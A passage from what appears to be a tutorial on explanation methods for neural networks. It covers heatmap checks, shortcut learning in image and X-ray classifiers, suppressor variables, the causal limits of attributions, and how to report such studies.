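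3. **Random weights.** Compute heatmaps for at least 20 fully randomised networks, and compare them with the original both with and without signs. Include a simple map that doesn't use the network, such as an edge map.
4. **Several seeds.** Train five to ten networks on the same data, check that they are about equally accurate, and compare their heatmaps. Compare the effects of occluding the same segments too.

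Anyone with access to a finished network's weights can do the first three. The fourth requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the network, so it is usually not feasible for a large language model.

The similarity between seeds should be compared with the similarity to random networks, using the same kind of measure for both. Suppose the correlation between seeds is 0.6. If the correlation with random networks is 0.05, most of the similarity between seeds comes from training. If it is 0.55, the heatmaps mostly show the input and the architecture.

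| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Repeat runs differ | The method needs more samples. |
| Small changes alter the heatmap but not the output | The method is unstable, or the network switches between redundant features. |
| Random networks give similar heatmaps | The heatmap mostly reflects the input or the architecture, or the task has only one possible object to mark. |
| Seeds differ, and so do the effects of occlusion | The networks rely on different features. |
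| Seeds differ, but the effects of occlusion agree | The method adds variation of its own. |

Ten networks form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each network appears in nine of them. To calculate an interval for the average correlation between seeds, the user should therefore resample whole networks instead of pairs. If the claim is meant to apply to new patients, the user should resample patients too.

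## Finding shortcuts and errors in the data

Explanations can help find shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the collected data but not for the intended reason. Accuracy tests usually miss them because held-out examples tend to contain the same shortcuts. Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

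### The copyright tag

The best-known case is the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises local image patterns and passes the summary to a linear classifier. On horses, the network had an average precision of 82% and the older model 80%. Average precision here measures how well a model ranks the horse images above the rest.

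LRP heatmaps showed a difference between the two classifiers that was not visible in these figures. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they often highlighted the lower left corner, where about 20% of the horse images had a copyright tag. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

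The tag can't account for the whole 80%, since most horse images don't have one. Many of the others came from riding competitions, and the classifier also used the hurdles in them. It had a similar weakness with boats, which it recognised mainly by the water. For a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane", with strong evidence against "boat".

To measure this reliance on context, Lapuschkin and colleagues calculated

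μ = average positive attribution per pixel outside the object's box / average inside it

A μ of 2 means background pixels get, on average, twice as much positive attribution as object pixels. A high μ is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault, because context can be legitimate evidence.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

In 2020, many researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. In most of the training sets, the positive images came from one source and the negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

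DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a training set by combining 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. They built a second set, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each set and tested them on both.

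The networks did well on new images from their own set. But those trained on the first set lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish images, and those trained on the Spanish set also did poorly on the first. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop also persisted when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so differences in how the two sources defined a positive case don't seem to explain it.

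Heatmaps helped identify the cause. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image borders, arrows and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test the letters' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million.

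In a control test with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, no swap lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the upper corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

These edits show that the networks used the letters and the shoulders' position in the tested images, but they don't show how much of the overall accuracy came from either. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from the external tests and from shortcuts that might work in both sets.

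Such shared shortcuts also limit what an external test can show. In images from either set, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that uses sex as a clue will keep part of its accuracy at the second. A small drop in accuracy at a new hospital therefore doesn't prove that the network detects the disease, though a large drop is still a warning.

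### From single heatmaps to whole data sets

Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, and a rare shortcut is easy to miss. If 1% of a class's images contain one, a random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including any of them. The user needs about 300 images for a 95% chance. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, instead groups the heatmaps of a whole class so that the user can inspect a few examples from each group. The procedure requires a choice at almost every step:

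1. **Choose the inputs and the target output.** The usual choice is all images of one class and the logit for that class. It makes sense to include the training images, because the network learned its shortcuts from them.
2. **Compute the attributions.** Use the same method and settings for every image, or the groups may reflect the settings.
3. **Align and shrink the heatmaps.** They need a common shape, and smaller ones are easier to compare. Shrinking too far can erase a small artefact. If each new cell averages 8 by 8 pixels, a mark of 2 by 2 pixels keeps only a sixteenth of its strength.
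4. **Measure similarity.** Connect each heatmap to those most like it. Dividing each one by its total absolute attribution first prevents the groups from simply reflecting how large the logits were.
5. **Find the groups.** Spectral clustering calculates a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the connections. A large gap between two successive eigenvalues suggests well-separated groups.
6. **Inspect the groups.** View images and heatmaps from each, including the smallest.

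A small example shows how the eigenvalues indicate the number of groups. Suppose there are four heatmaps. The first and second have a similarity of 1, as do the third and fourth. The second and third have a similarity of 0.1, and all other pairs have 0. Let W be the matrix of these similarities and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The eigenvalues of D − W are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. Two are at or near zero and the others are much larger, so there are two groups.

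For horses, the analysis found four groups in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright images and one in wide images. These were separate groups because the comparison depends on position. An artefact that appears in a different place in every image may therefore form no group unless the user first aligns the heatmaps on it or compares internal features instead of pixels.

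The analysis also revealed a fault in the deep network, which had appeared to work properly on horse images. The developers had made the training images square by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane images, this mostly added plain blue sky, and the network learned to use the padding as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

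### CoRelAy and ViRelAy

Anders and colleagues provide software for this work, CoRelAy, alongside their LRP program Zennit. CoRelAy runs the analysis as a series of replaceable steps and can store intermediate results, so a user can change the clustering without repeating the earlier calculations. An example in the paper uses eight eigenvalues, tries every number of clusters from 2 to 20, and plots the heatmaps as points in two dimensions using t-SNE.

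ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. The user selects points on the map to see the original images, their heatmaps, or both superimposed. For the class "bird", the points formed one fairly uniform cloud. For "horse", several small groups were separate from the main one, and their images all had copyright notices. Small groups are a good place to start looking for shortcuts, but t-SNE can exaggerate separations, so a separate group isn't by itself evidence of one.

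To test the software, Anders and colleagues used ten pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with five training runs for each pair. They added a grey square of 2 by 2 pixels to half the training images of one class, then to the test images of the other class. Networks trained with the square were consistently less accurate on these test images than networks trained without it, so they had learned to use the square as a shortcut.

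A score for how cleanly the heatmap clusters separate was considerably higher for the faulty networks in some pairs, but not all. The score can help a user decide which classes to inspect first, but a low score doesn't show that a class is free of shortcuts.

### Models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a model that someone else trained on a large collection of images without task labels. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the developer trains a small classifier on these representations. A shortcut in the representation can affect every classifier built on it.

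Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined this in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* with PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on its representations, using X-rays from the same American hospital and online collection of COVID-19 images as the earlier study. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every hospital image correctly, but on the online collection its average accuracy was only 75.2%, and 40% of the patients without COVID-19 got a positive result.

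An accuracy figure for each source would have revealed the problem, but developers don't always know where their images came from. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore explained the representation itself, using a method called BiLRP. It starts from the similarity of two images, which is the sum of the products of their representation values φₘ. It then assigns a score to each pair of pixels, with pixel i in the first image and pixel j in the second:

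R(i, j) = Σₘ Rᵢ(φₘ, x) · Rⱼ(φₘ, x′)

Here Rᵢ(φₘ, x) is the LRP score of pixel i for the value φₘ. Suppose a representation has two values, one for printed text and one for the lungs. If these values are (3, 1) for one X-ray and (2, 1) for another, the similarity is 3 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 7, of which 6 comes from text. Kauffmann and colleagues show two pairs of COVID-19 X-rays in which the similarity also came from text on both images.

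Researchers also found shortcuts in general image models. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to recognise different crops of the same picture, relied on the trucks themselves. For pictures of fish, all three models focused on the people holding the fish.

| Model and task | Ordinary test images | Changed test images |
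|---|---|---|
| CLIP, eight kinds of truck | 85.0% | 80.5% with a logo on every image |
| SimCLR, 16 kinds of fish | 82.2% | 78.6% on images with people |
| Barlow Twins, 16 kinds of fish | 83.1% | 75.6% on images with people |

*The values are accuracies. For the images with people, the researchers also rebalanced the classes.*

Fish may be harder to recognise when a person is in the picture, so a shortcut may not explain the whole drop. But a network trained with labels was generally more stable in the same comparisons, which suggests that the training method contributed to the drop.

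The effect also occurs in models that look for defects in manufactured products. One simple model measured how far each image was from its nearest neighbours among images of defect-free products. LRP scores for different frequencies showed that it relied partly on fine, irrelevant detail in the background. When Kauffmann and colleagues then switched to a resizing program that produced smoother, better images, the share of defective products that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

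They describe their study as the first to show such effects in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in every anomaly detection model it examined. It also found that combining several models reduced the problem, probably because each had its own shortcuts.

### Confirming a suspected shortcut

A possible shortcut found with a heatmap or cluster, such as a tag, is worth testing both by removing it from images and by adding it to them. Removing the tag shows whether the prediction depends on it, and adding it shows whether it can produce the prediction without the real object.

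Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a simple measure for adding a feature. Take images that don't contain it and that the model doesn't assign to the suspected class. Add the feature to each. Then

spurious score = share of these images that the model now assigns to the suspected class

If adding the tag to 200 such images changes 180 predictions to "horse", the score is 0.9. The score counts only changed predictions, so the user should also record the average change in the "horse" logit. A tag that raises this logit without changing the predictions for these images may still change the prediction for an image that the model already scores close to "horse".

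Each edit needs a control, such as the random patches in the X-ray study, because any visible change might affect the model's output. A large effect in one pair of images shows that the shortcut exists, but the effect should be averaged over a few hundred images to measure how much it matters.

The last step is to measure accuracy on data from another source, preferably one where the suspected feature has no link to the label. Both classes should come from that source. If the new positive images come from one hospital and the negative ones from another, the test may contain the same flaw as the training data.

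### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues used their score to set up a harder test. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They called a network faulty if its spurious score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and feature. They compared heatmaps using SSIM, an index of image similarity. The table shows their results for the tag on hand X-rays.

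| Method | Faulty network's heatmap and an ideal one that marks only the tag | Faulty and normal networks, images without the tag | Faulty and normal networks, images with the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The first column shows that all four methods found the tag fairly well when it was in the image. The third column shows that their heatmaps were partly similar for a normal network, so a highlighted tag can be a false alarm. Guided backpropagation was best at marking the tag but worst at distinguishing the two networks. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

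The second column covers the case where an auditor has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal the fault in this situation. Most of the values are low, so the two networks' heatmaps differed. But heatmaps also differ between networks trained with different seeds. An auditor with one network has no normal version to compare it with, and nothing in a heatmap of an untagged hand suggests a tag.

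They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew about the possible shortcuts and others didn't. The median answers for the faulty classifiers were:

| What participants saw | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
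| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores for concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat less confident in the faulty classifiers, but only those who knew about the shortcuts and saw TCAV scores tended to reject the classifiers. TCAV tests concepts that people specify, so someone had to suggest the tag or stripes first.

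Lapuschkin and colleagues did find a shortcut that nobody had suspected, the aeroplane padding, but they had heatmaps of many images that contained it and compared them systematically. Unknown shortcuts are easier to find when the audit covers images that contain them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare methods on this task. Like the study by Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from faulty models with those from clean models, which auditors rarely have.

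An audit therefore shouldn't depend on someone noticing a strange heatmap. The auditor can start by asking the people who collected the data for a list of possible shortcuts, such as scanner type, hospital, patient position and printed text, and then test each one. When testing with heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected feature and explaining the class that the feature makes the model more likely to predict. Clustering the heatmaps can add possible shortcuts to the list, but not ones that the heatmaps fail to show, such as blur.

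Tests of the data can reveal more possible shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, the data set contains that shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

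An auditor can also cover the same large central area in every X-ray, so that no lung is visible, and train a new network on what remains. If this network predicts the disease well, the borders contain information about the label. This doesn't show that the original network uses that information, so the auditor still needs the editing test.

### Removing a shortcut

The best remedy is usually better data. In an interview with Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians help identify likely shortcuts before training. Janizek says changing the data made a much bigger difference than changing the network's design. Automated checks can help with large collections. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a program that standardises X-rays and selects some for manual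 review.

Developers who can't collect new data can edit the old images, but careless editing can create a new shortcut. If they cover the tags on horse photographs with grey boxes, the boxes will predict "horse" just as well as the tags did. Cropping or covering the same corner in every image is safer, as is adding tags at random to images of all classes.

Reweighting leaves the images alone and changes how much each one counts in training. Suppose 800 of 1,000 positive X-rays have an arrow, compared with 200 of 1,000 negative ones. A suitable weight for each image is

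weight = P(label) · P(arrow status) / P(label and arrow status)

Positive images with an arrow get a weight of 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625, and positive images without one get 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.5. Each group then counts as 500 images, as does each group of negative images, so the arrow no longer predicts the label. Weighting fails if no negative image has an arrow, because no weight can replace missing examples. The early COVID-19 data had this problem with image sources.

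Developers can also retrain the network with a penalty on attributions outside the lungs. Heatmaps are then a poor check on whether the retraining worked, because the penalty directly trains the network to produce acceptable heatmaps.

If retraining is too expensive, developers can suppress the feature inside the model. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps that responded most strongly to text from an early layer of CLIP. This leaves the classifiers built on the model unchanged but may harm tasks that require reading, such as recognising a road sign.

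After any of these remedies, the developer should repeat the editing test on new images and measure accuracy separately for images with and without the shortcut. Overall accuracy can be misleading, for example when a test set has 200 horses with a tag, 800 horses without one and 9,000 other images, all untagged. With such a test set, the developer also adds tags to copies of the other images and tests the copies separately.

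| Test images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Horses with a tag | 98% | 90% |
| Horses without a tag | 70% | 88% |
| Other images without a tag | 97% | 95% |
| Other images with an added tag | 15% | 93% |
| Original test set as a whole | 94.9% | 94.3% |

Overall accuracy falls slightly even though the remedy worked, because using the tag raised accuracy on the original test set. If accuracy on untagged horses had stayed at 70%, the network might have stopped using the tag without getting better at recognising horses.

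A network that can no longer use one shortcut may also come to rely on another, such as the hurdles. The developer should cluster the heatmaps again, test any new suspects, and repeat the test on data from another source. If the remedy involved retraining, checking several seeds is worthwhile because one run may avoid the shortcut by chance.

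## What may be concluded and how to report it

An explanation describes a model, but readers often want to use it to learn about the world. Suppose a network predicts a disease from blood tests, and an explanation method gives cholesterol the highest score for one patient. A reader could draw any of four conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
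| Use in one case | The network used this patient's cholesterol value. | Change the value, run the network again and compare the outputs. |
| General use | The network uses cholesterol. | Repeat the test on many representative patients, with other features as controls. |
| Association | Patients with the disease tend to have higher cholesterol. | Compare cholesterol in people with and without the disease, preferably in new data. |
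| Causation | High cholesterol causes the disease. | Run a randomised experiment, or analyse data under stated assumptions about causes. |

These claims don't imply one another. A network may ignore cholesterol even though cholesterol is associated with the disease, because another blood test carries the same information. And even if the network relies on a real association for every patient, the disease may be raising cholesterol rather than cholesterol causing the disease.

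### Features that matter only to the model

A model can use a feature that has nothing to do with the label. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a model on a small sample with 20 random features and a target unrelated to any of them. The model learned chance patterns, and SHAP values correctly showed that it relied on the features.

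Permutation importance gave a different result. This method shuffles one feature's values among the test cases and measures how much the model's error rises. The error hardly changed for any of the 20 features, because none of them helped the model predict new cases. Both results were correct, but someone who read the SHAP values as a finding about the data would have reported chance patterns as real. Molnar and colleagues therefore advise users to state their goal in detail before the analysis, and to draw conclusions about the data only from models that predict new cases well.

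### Suppressor variables

Good predictions on new cases don't guarantee that the features a model uses are associated with the label. Imagine two microphones. Microphone a records a voice and traffic noise, while microphone b records only the traffic:

a = signal + noise, b = noise

The best model is a − b, which removes the noise and recovers the signal exactly. It weights b as heavily as a, although b contains none of the voice. Features like b are called suppressor variables. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) use a similar example to argue that popular explanation methods can't do much of what people expect of them.

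Suppose the signal is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows two recordings with the same signal.

| | Recording 1 | Recording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | 2 | −2 |
| Inputs (a, b) | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Output a − b | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | (3, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| Conditional Shapley values | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.12, 0.88) |

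Gradient times input and interventional Shapley values give the same scores as integrated gradients here. In recording 2, all three rank b first and count a, the only microphone that picked up the voice, as evidence against the correct answer. Conditional Shapley values also give b most of the credit, because a alone would suggest a signal of −1.

Real suppressors usually cancel only part of the noise. If c is the correlation between b and the noise in a, and σ stands for their standard deviations, the best linear model has the weights

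weight of b / weight of a = −c · σₐ / σ_b

With c = 0.8, σₐ = 1 and σ_b = 0.2, b gets four times the weight of a.

Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to determine whether a reading is high for that patient. An explanation may therefore give age a large score, and a reader could wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease. Lighting and weather can play the same role in photographs.

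Removal tests don't expose the problem. In the microphone example, the sign of a alone gives the correct signal in 84% of recordings, b alone is no better than guessing, and a − b is always right. Deleting b lowers accuracy from 100% to 84%, so a method does better on a removal test if it scores b highly. The table shows which measurements can distinguish the different kinds of feature.

| Feature | Interventional attribution | Test error rises when shuffled | Associated with the label by itself |
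|---|---|---|---|
| Informative and used | yes | yes | yes |
| Informative copy that the model ignores | no | no | yes |
| Suppressor | yes | yes | no |
| Random feature used through overfitting | yes | no | no |

Two papers tested explanation methods on data with known suppressors. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), various methods failed to reject suppressors in simulated data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the methods' scores and shows that several give suppressors non-zero scores when features are correlated. It adds that keeping only the top-ranked features typically doesn't help, as recording 2 illustrates.

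These results show that the error is possible, but not how common it is. The 2021 paper says the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. It recommends simulations that resemble the user's own data.

### Is it wrong to score a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the label by itself. They call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary for checking models, making discoveries and choosing interventions. On this view, any non-zero score for b is an error.

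But the function a − b depends on b. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, require an explanation method to give a feature a non-zero score if changing that feature alone changes the output. An engineer needs to know that the output depends on b, because the system will fail if microphone b breaks. A developer who removed b as irrelevant would reduce accuracy by 16 percentage points.

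Haufe and colleagues write that changing the suppressor wouldn't affect the output in an example like this one. That is true if the traffic gets louder, because both microphones record the change and the model cancels it. But if only b's recorded value changes, the output changes by the same amount. Whether the model "uses" b depends on which of these changes you mean.

The proposed property also has a drawback. Suppose people get a disease if they have exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant occurs independently in half the population. Half of the people with a given variant get the disease, as do half of those without it, so neither variant by itself is associated with the disease. A method with the property would give both variants a score of zero, although together they determine who gets the disease. Researchers hope to discover interactions like this one with explanation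 methods.

Giving b a nonzero score is therefore correct as a claim about the model but misleading as a claim about association. Users can test the association by comparing the feature with the label in the data. Haufe and his colleagues have also developed explanation methods that make a similar comparison. Their Pattern method relates each feature separately to a linear model's output. In the microphone example, the output equals the signal, which is unrelated to b, so Pattern gives b a score of zero.

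If a discrimination audit finds that a hiring model puts weight on gender, the model may be using gender to predict performance or to remove a difference between men and women from a test score. Haufe and colleagues point out that the weight alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so an auditor would need to compare gender, test scores and later performance in the data.

### A visible mark and an informative mark

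Clark and colleagues also used their watermark experiment to test whether heatmaps can distinguish an informative feature from an uninformative one. They trained their cat and dog networks in three settings. In the first, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a watermark. In the second, half of the photographs of each animal had one, so the watermark was unrelated to the label. In the third, none of the training photographs had a watermark.

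Networks from the first setting clearly used the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 when the watermark was more common on dogs, but only 0.79 when it was equally common on both animals. The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in how strongly the heatmap marked that area. Whether the watermark had been informative or equally common in training explained only 2% to 3%. The heatmaps marked the watermark most strongly for networks trained without watermarks.

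Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is and are largely independent of the model. The second claim is too strong. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half had the watermark, so the watermark probably disturbed their outputs, and a faithful heatmap should show that. But someone who saw only the heatmaps would have had little chance of telling which networks had learned to associate the watermark with dogs. That requires editing the image and checking the data, as in the earlier shortcut cases.

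### From association to cause

Sarpong and Commey list three causal claims that have appeared in applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They argue that no standard attribution method supports any of these claims without strong additional assumptions.

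The user can test the two statements about predictions by changing the input, but running the model can't settle the statement about the underlying phenomenon, because that statement is about the world.

Advice based on a model's output can go wrong even when the explanation is faithful. Suppose a network uses body temperature to predict an infection. A drug that lowers the temperature will lower the predicted probability of infection without curing the infection. Haufe and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations can recommend such changes, or changes to a suppressor. They also cite work showing that a reliable recommendation generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relationships between the variables, which researchers rarely have.

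### Location and meaning

A heatmap shows where something important may be, but not what it is. For example, a heatmap might highlight the T wave, the rounded bump after the main spike of a heartbeat. Arends and colleagues note that the important feature could then be the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval, which is the time from the start of the main spike to the end of the T wave. A doctor would interpret these quite differently.

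They propose six levels of explanation for ECG models:

| Level | What the explanation provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | only a prediction | atrial fibrillation: 97% |
| 1 | a location | a heatmap marks the area of the P wave |
| 2 | the effect of a change | shortening an interval makes the model more confident of a normal rhythm |
| 3 | a named feature | a raised ST segment in one lead |
| 4 | a reason why the feature supports the diagnosis | the raised segment and matching changes elsewhere suggest a heart attack |
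| 5 | an expert's account | findings, medical history and published evidence together |

Heatmaps are at level 1. To reach level 2, the user can change one property at a time. Suppose a network gives a heartbeat a 0.80 probability of a disorder, and the heatmap marks the T wave. If lowering the T wave by a fifth changes the probability to 0.78, but moving the wave 40 milliseconds earlier changes it to 0.35, the network is responding mainly to timing. The altered heartbeats should still look like real ones, which may require a generative model.

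A list of separate scores doesn't show that one feature's meaning depends on another, so combinations of features need their own tests. Arends and colleagues mention, for example, that a raised ST segment in two of the chest leads isn't necessarily a sign of disease, but becomes one when certain changes appear elsewhere.

A higher-level explanation is more informative but not necessarily more faithful. A language model could write an expert-level account of an ECG without any information about how another network reached its prediction. Such an account would need the same tests as a heatmap.

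### How people misread explanations

If heatmaps help people understand a network, they should also help people predict what it will do. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes two experiments that tested this. Chandrasekaran et al. (2017) found that heatmaps didn't improve people's predictions of how a network would answer questions about images. Alqaraawi et al. (2020) found that heatmaps only slightly helped people predict a network's output for new images.

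Explanations can also affect people's trust without improving their judgement. Haufe and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. They also cite studies that found no relation between the trust people gained from explanations and the AI's performance. These studies cover particular tasks and kinds of explanation, so they don't prove that explanations never help.

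Heatmaps are hard to judge partly because they tend to look reasonable. Leavitt and Morcos point out that gradient-based methods emphasise edges, which people also notice first. A viewer may therefore recognise the outline of a cat and feel that the network's decision makes sense, even if the heatmap reveals little about the network. They compare inspecting such pictures to taking a Rorschach test, in which people see their own expectations in inkblots.

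Expectations can also lead an expert to reject a faithful explanation when the network has learned a pattern that nobody knew about.

Selecting examples makes the problem worse. Suppose the heatmaps are random and the region a researcher expects to matter covers a tenth of each image. The highest-scoring pixel will fall in that region in about 20 of 200 images, which is enough to fill a page with convincing pictures. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because it is natural to choose the clearest examples for a paper.

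Leavitt and Morcos recommend using heatmaps to form hypotheses that a test could prove wrong. "The network attends to the P wave" is too vague to test. A more precise version might be that, in at least 80% of held-out ECGs with a normal rhythm, flattening the P wave changes the output more than flattening any other stretch of the same length. The researcher should write the hypothesis down before running the test.

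### The debate in medicine

In a 2021 article, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam call current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope". They argue that these approaches are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and they recommend rigorous validation of the models instead.

A heatmap can show that a network relied on the same part of a mammogram as a radiologist, but not whether the network classified the tissue correctly. A radiologist may trust a cancer prediction more if the heatmap marks the lump that worried them, but it would probably also mark the lump if the network had mistaken a harmless one for cancer.

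Arends and colleagues add that there is no agreed way to tell which attribution method, if any, suits a given medical task. They cite a study in which clinicians rated ECG heatmaps only 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. As alternatives, they suggest testing models on diverse groups of patients, using interpretable models, or providing counterfactual and concept-based explanations.

Defenders of explanation methods can reply that the methods have uses beyond helping a doctor at the bedside. In their chest X-ray study, DeGrave and colleagues found shortcuts with the help of heatmaps, then confirmed them with edited images. Validation at another hospital can show that a network fails, but not why.

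Interpretable alternatives have limits too. The model a − b is about as simple as a model can be, yet readers can make the same mistake about b from its weights as from an attribution. Haufe and colleagues use this example to argue that interpretable models can't be understood without knowledge of the data either.

Another argument for explanation is legal. Haufe and colleagues quote a provision of the European AI Act that high-risk systems should enable the people who deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provision doesn't require heatmaps, and reliable probabilities, known error rates for different groups of patients and clear warnings about unsuitable images could do more to help a doctor use the output appropriately.

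The evidence supports using heatmaps during development and audits, where people can test a suspicion with experiments. It gives little support to a doctor who trusts or rejects a prediction about one patient based on whether the heatmap looks right.

### Overstated and defensible sentences

Most overstatements can be corrected by saying what the researchers did and which claim it supports. The figures in these examples are invented.

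| Overstated | Defensible |
|---|---|
| The network diagnosed atrial fibrillation because the P wave was missing. | Adding a typical P wave to this ECG lowered the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.93 to 0.40. |
| The network looks at the lungs. | In 400 held-out X-rays, covering part of the lungs lowered the logit by 2.1 on average. Covering an equal area elsewhere lowered it by 0.3. |
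| Age is a risk factor for the disease. | The network uses age. We found no association between age and the disease in these data, so the network may use age to adjust blood pressure. |
| The height of the T wave determined the prediction. | The heatmap marked the T wave. We have not tested whether its height, shape or timing mattered. |
| Earning €1,000 more would make the applicant more likely to repay. | Raising the recorded income by €1,000 increased the model's score by 1 point. We don't know how higher income would affect repayment. |
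| The model does not discriminate, because gender scored zero. | The interventional attribution for gender was zero. We also compared error rates for men and women, because other features may carry information about gender. |
| This gene drives the cancer. | The gene ranked among the top ten in nine of ten networks and was associated with the cancer in a second group of patients. No experiment has tested whether it has a causal role. |
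| The heatmaps show that the model is safe. | We found no reliance on the three shortcuts we tested. At two other hospitals, the model missed 8% and 11% of cases. |

### A ten-item reporting checklist

Readers can judge such sentences only if they know how the researchers obtained the scores. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, with three items on the question, four on the method and three on the evidence. The table applies the checklist to an invented network that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles.

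| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and target output | A ResNet-50 trained on 20,000 photographs of moles. The target is the melanoma logit minus the harmless-mole logit, explained separately for each photograph. |
| 2. Features and display | 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Signed scores, added over pixels and colour channels. No smoothing, and the same colour limits for every heatmap. |
| 3. Baseline | 50 randomly chosen training photographs of harmless moles. |
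| 4. Meaning of absence | Pixels take their values from one baseline photograph at a time. The scores are averages over all 50. |
| 5. Path or sampling | Integrated gradients along a straight line, with 100 steps per baseline. |
| 6. Mathematical properties | The scores add up to the output minus the average output for the baselines. They do not determine the effect of a small change to one square. |
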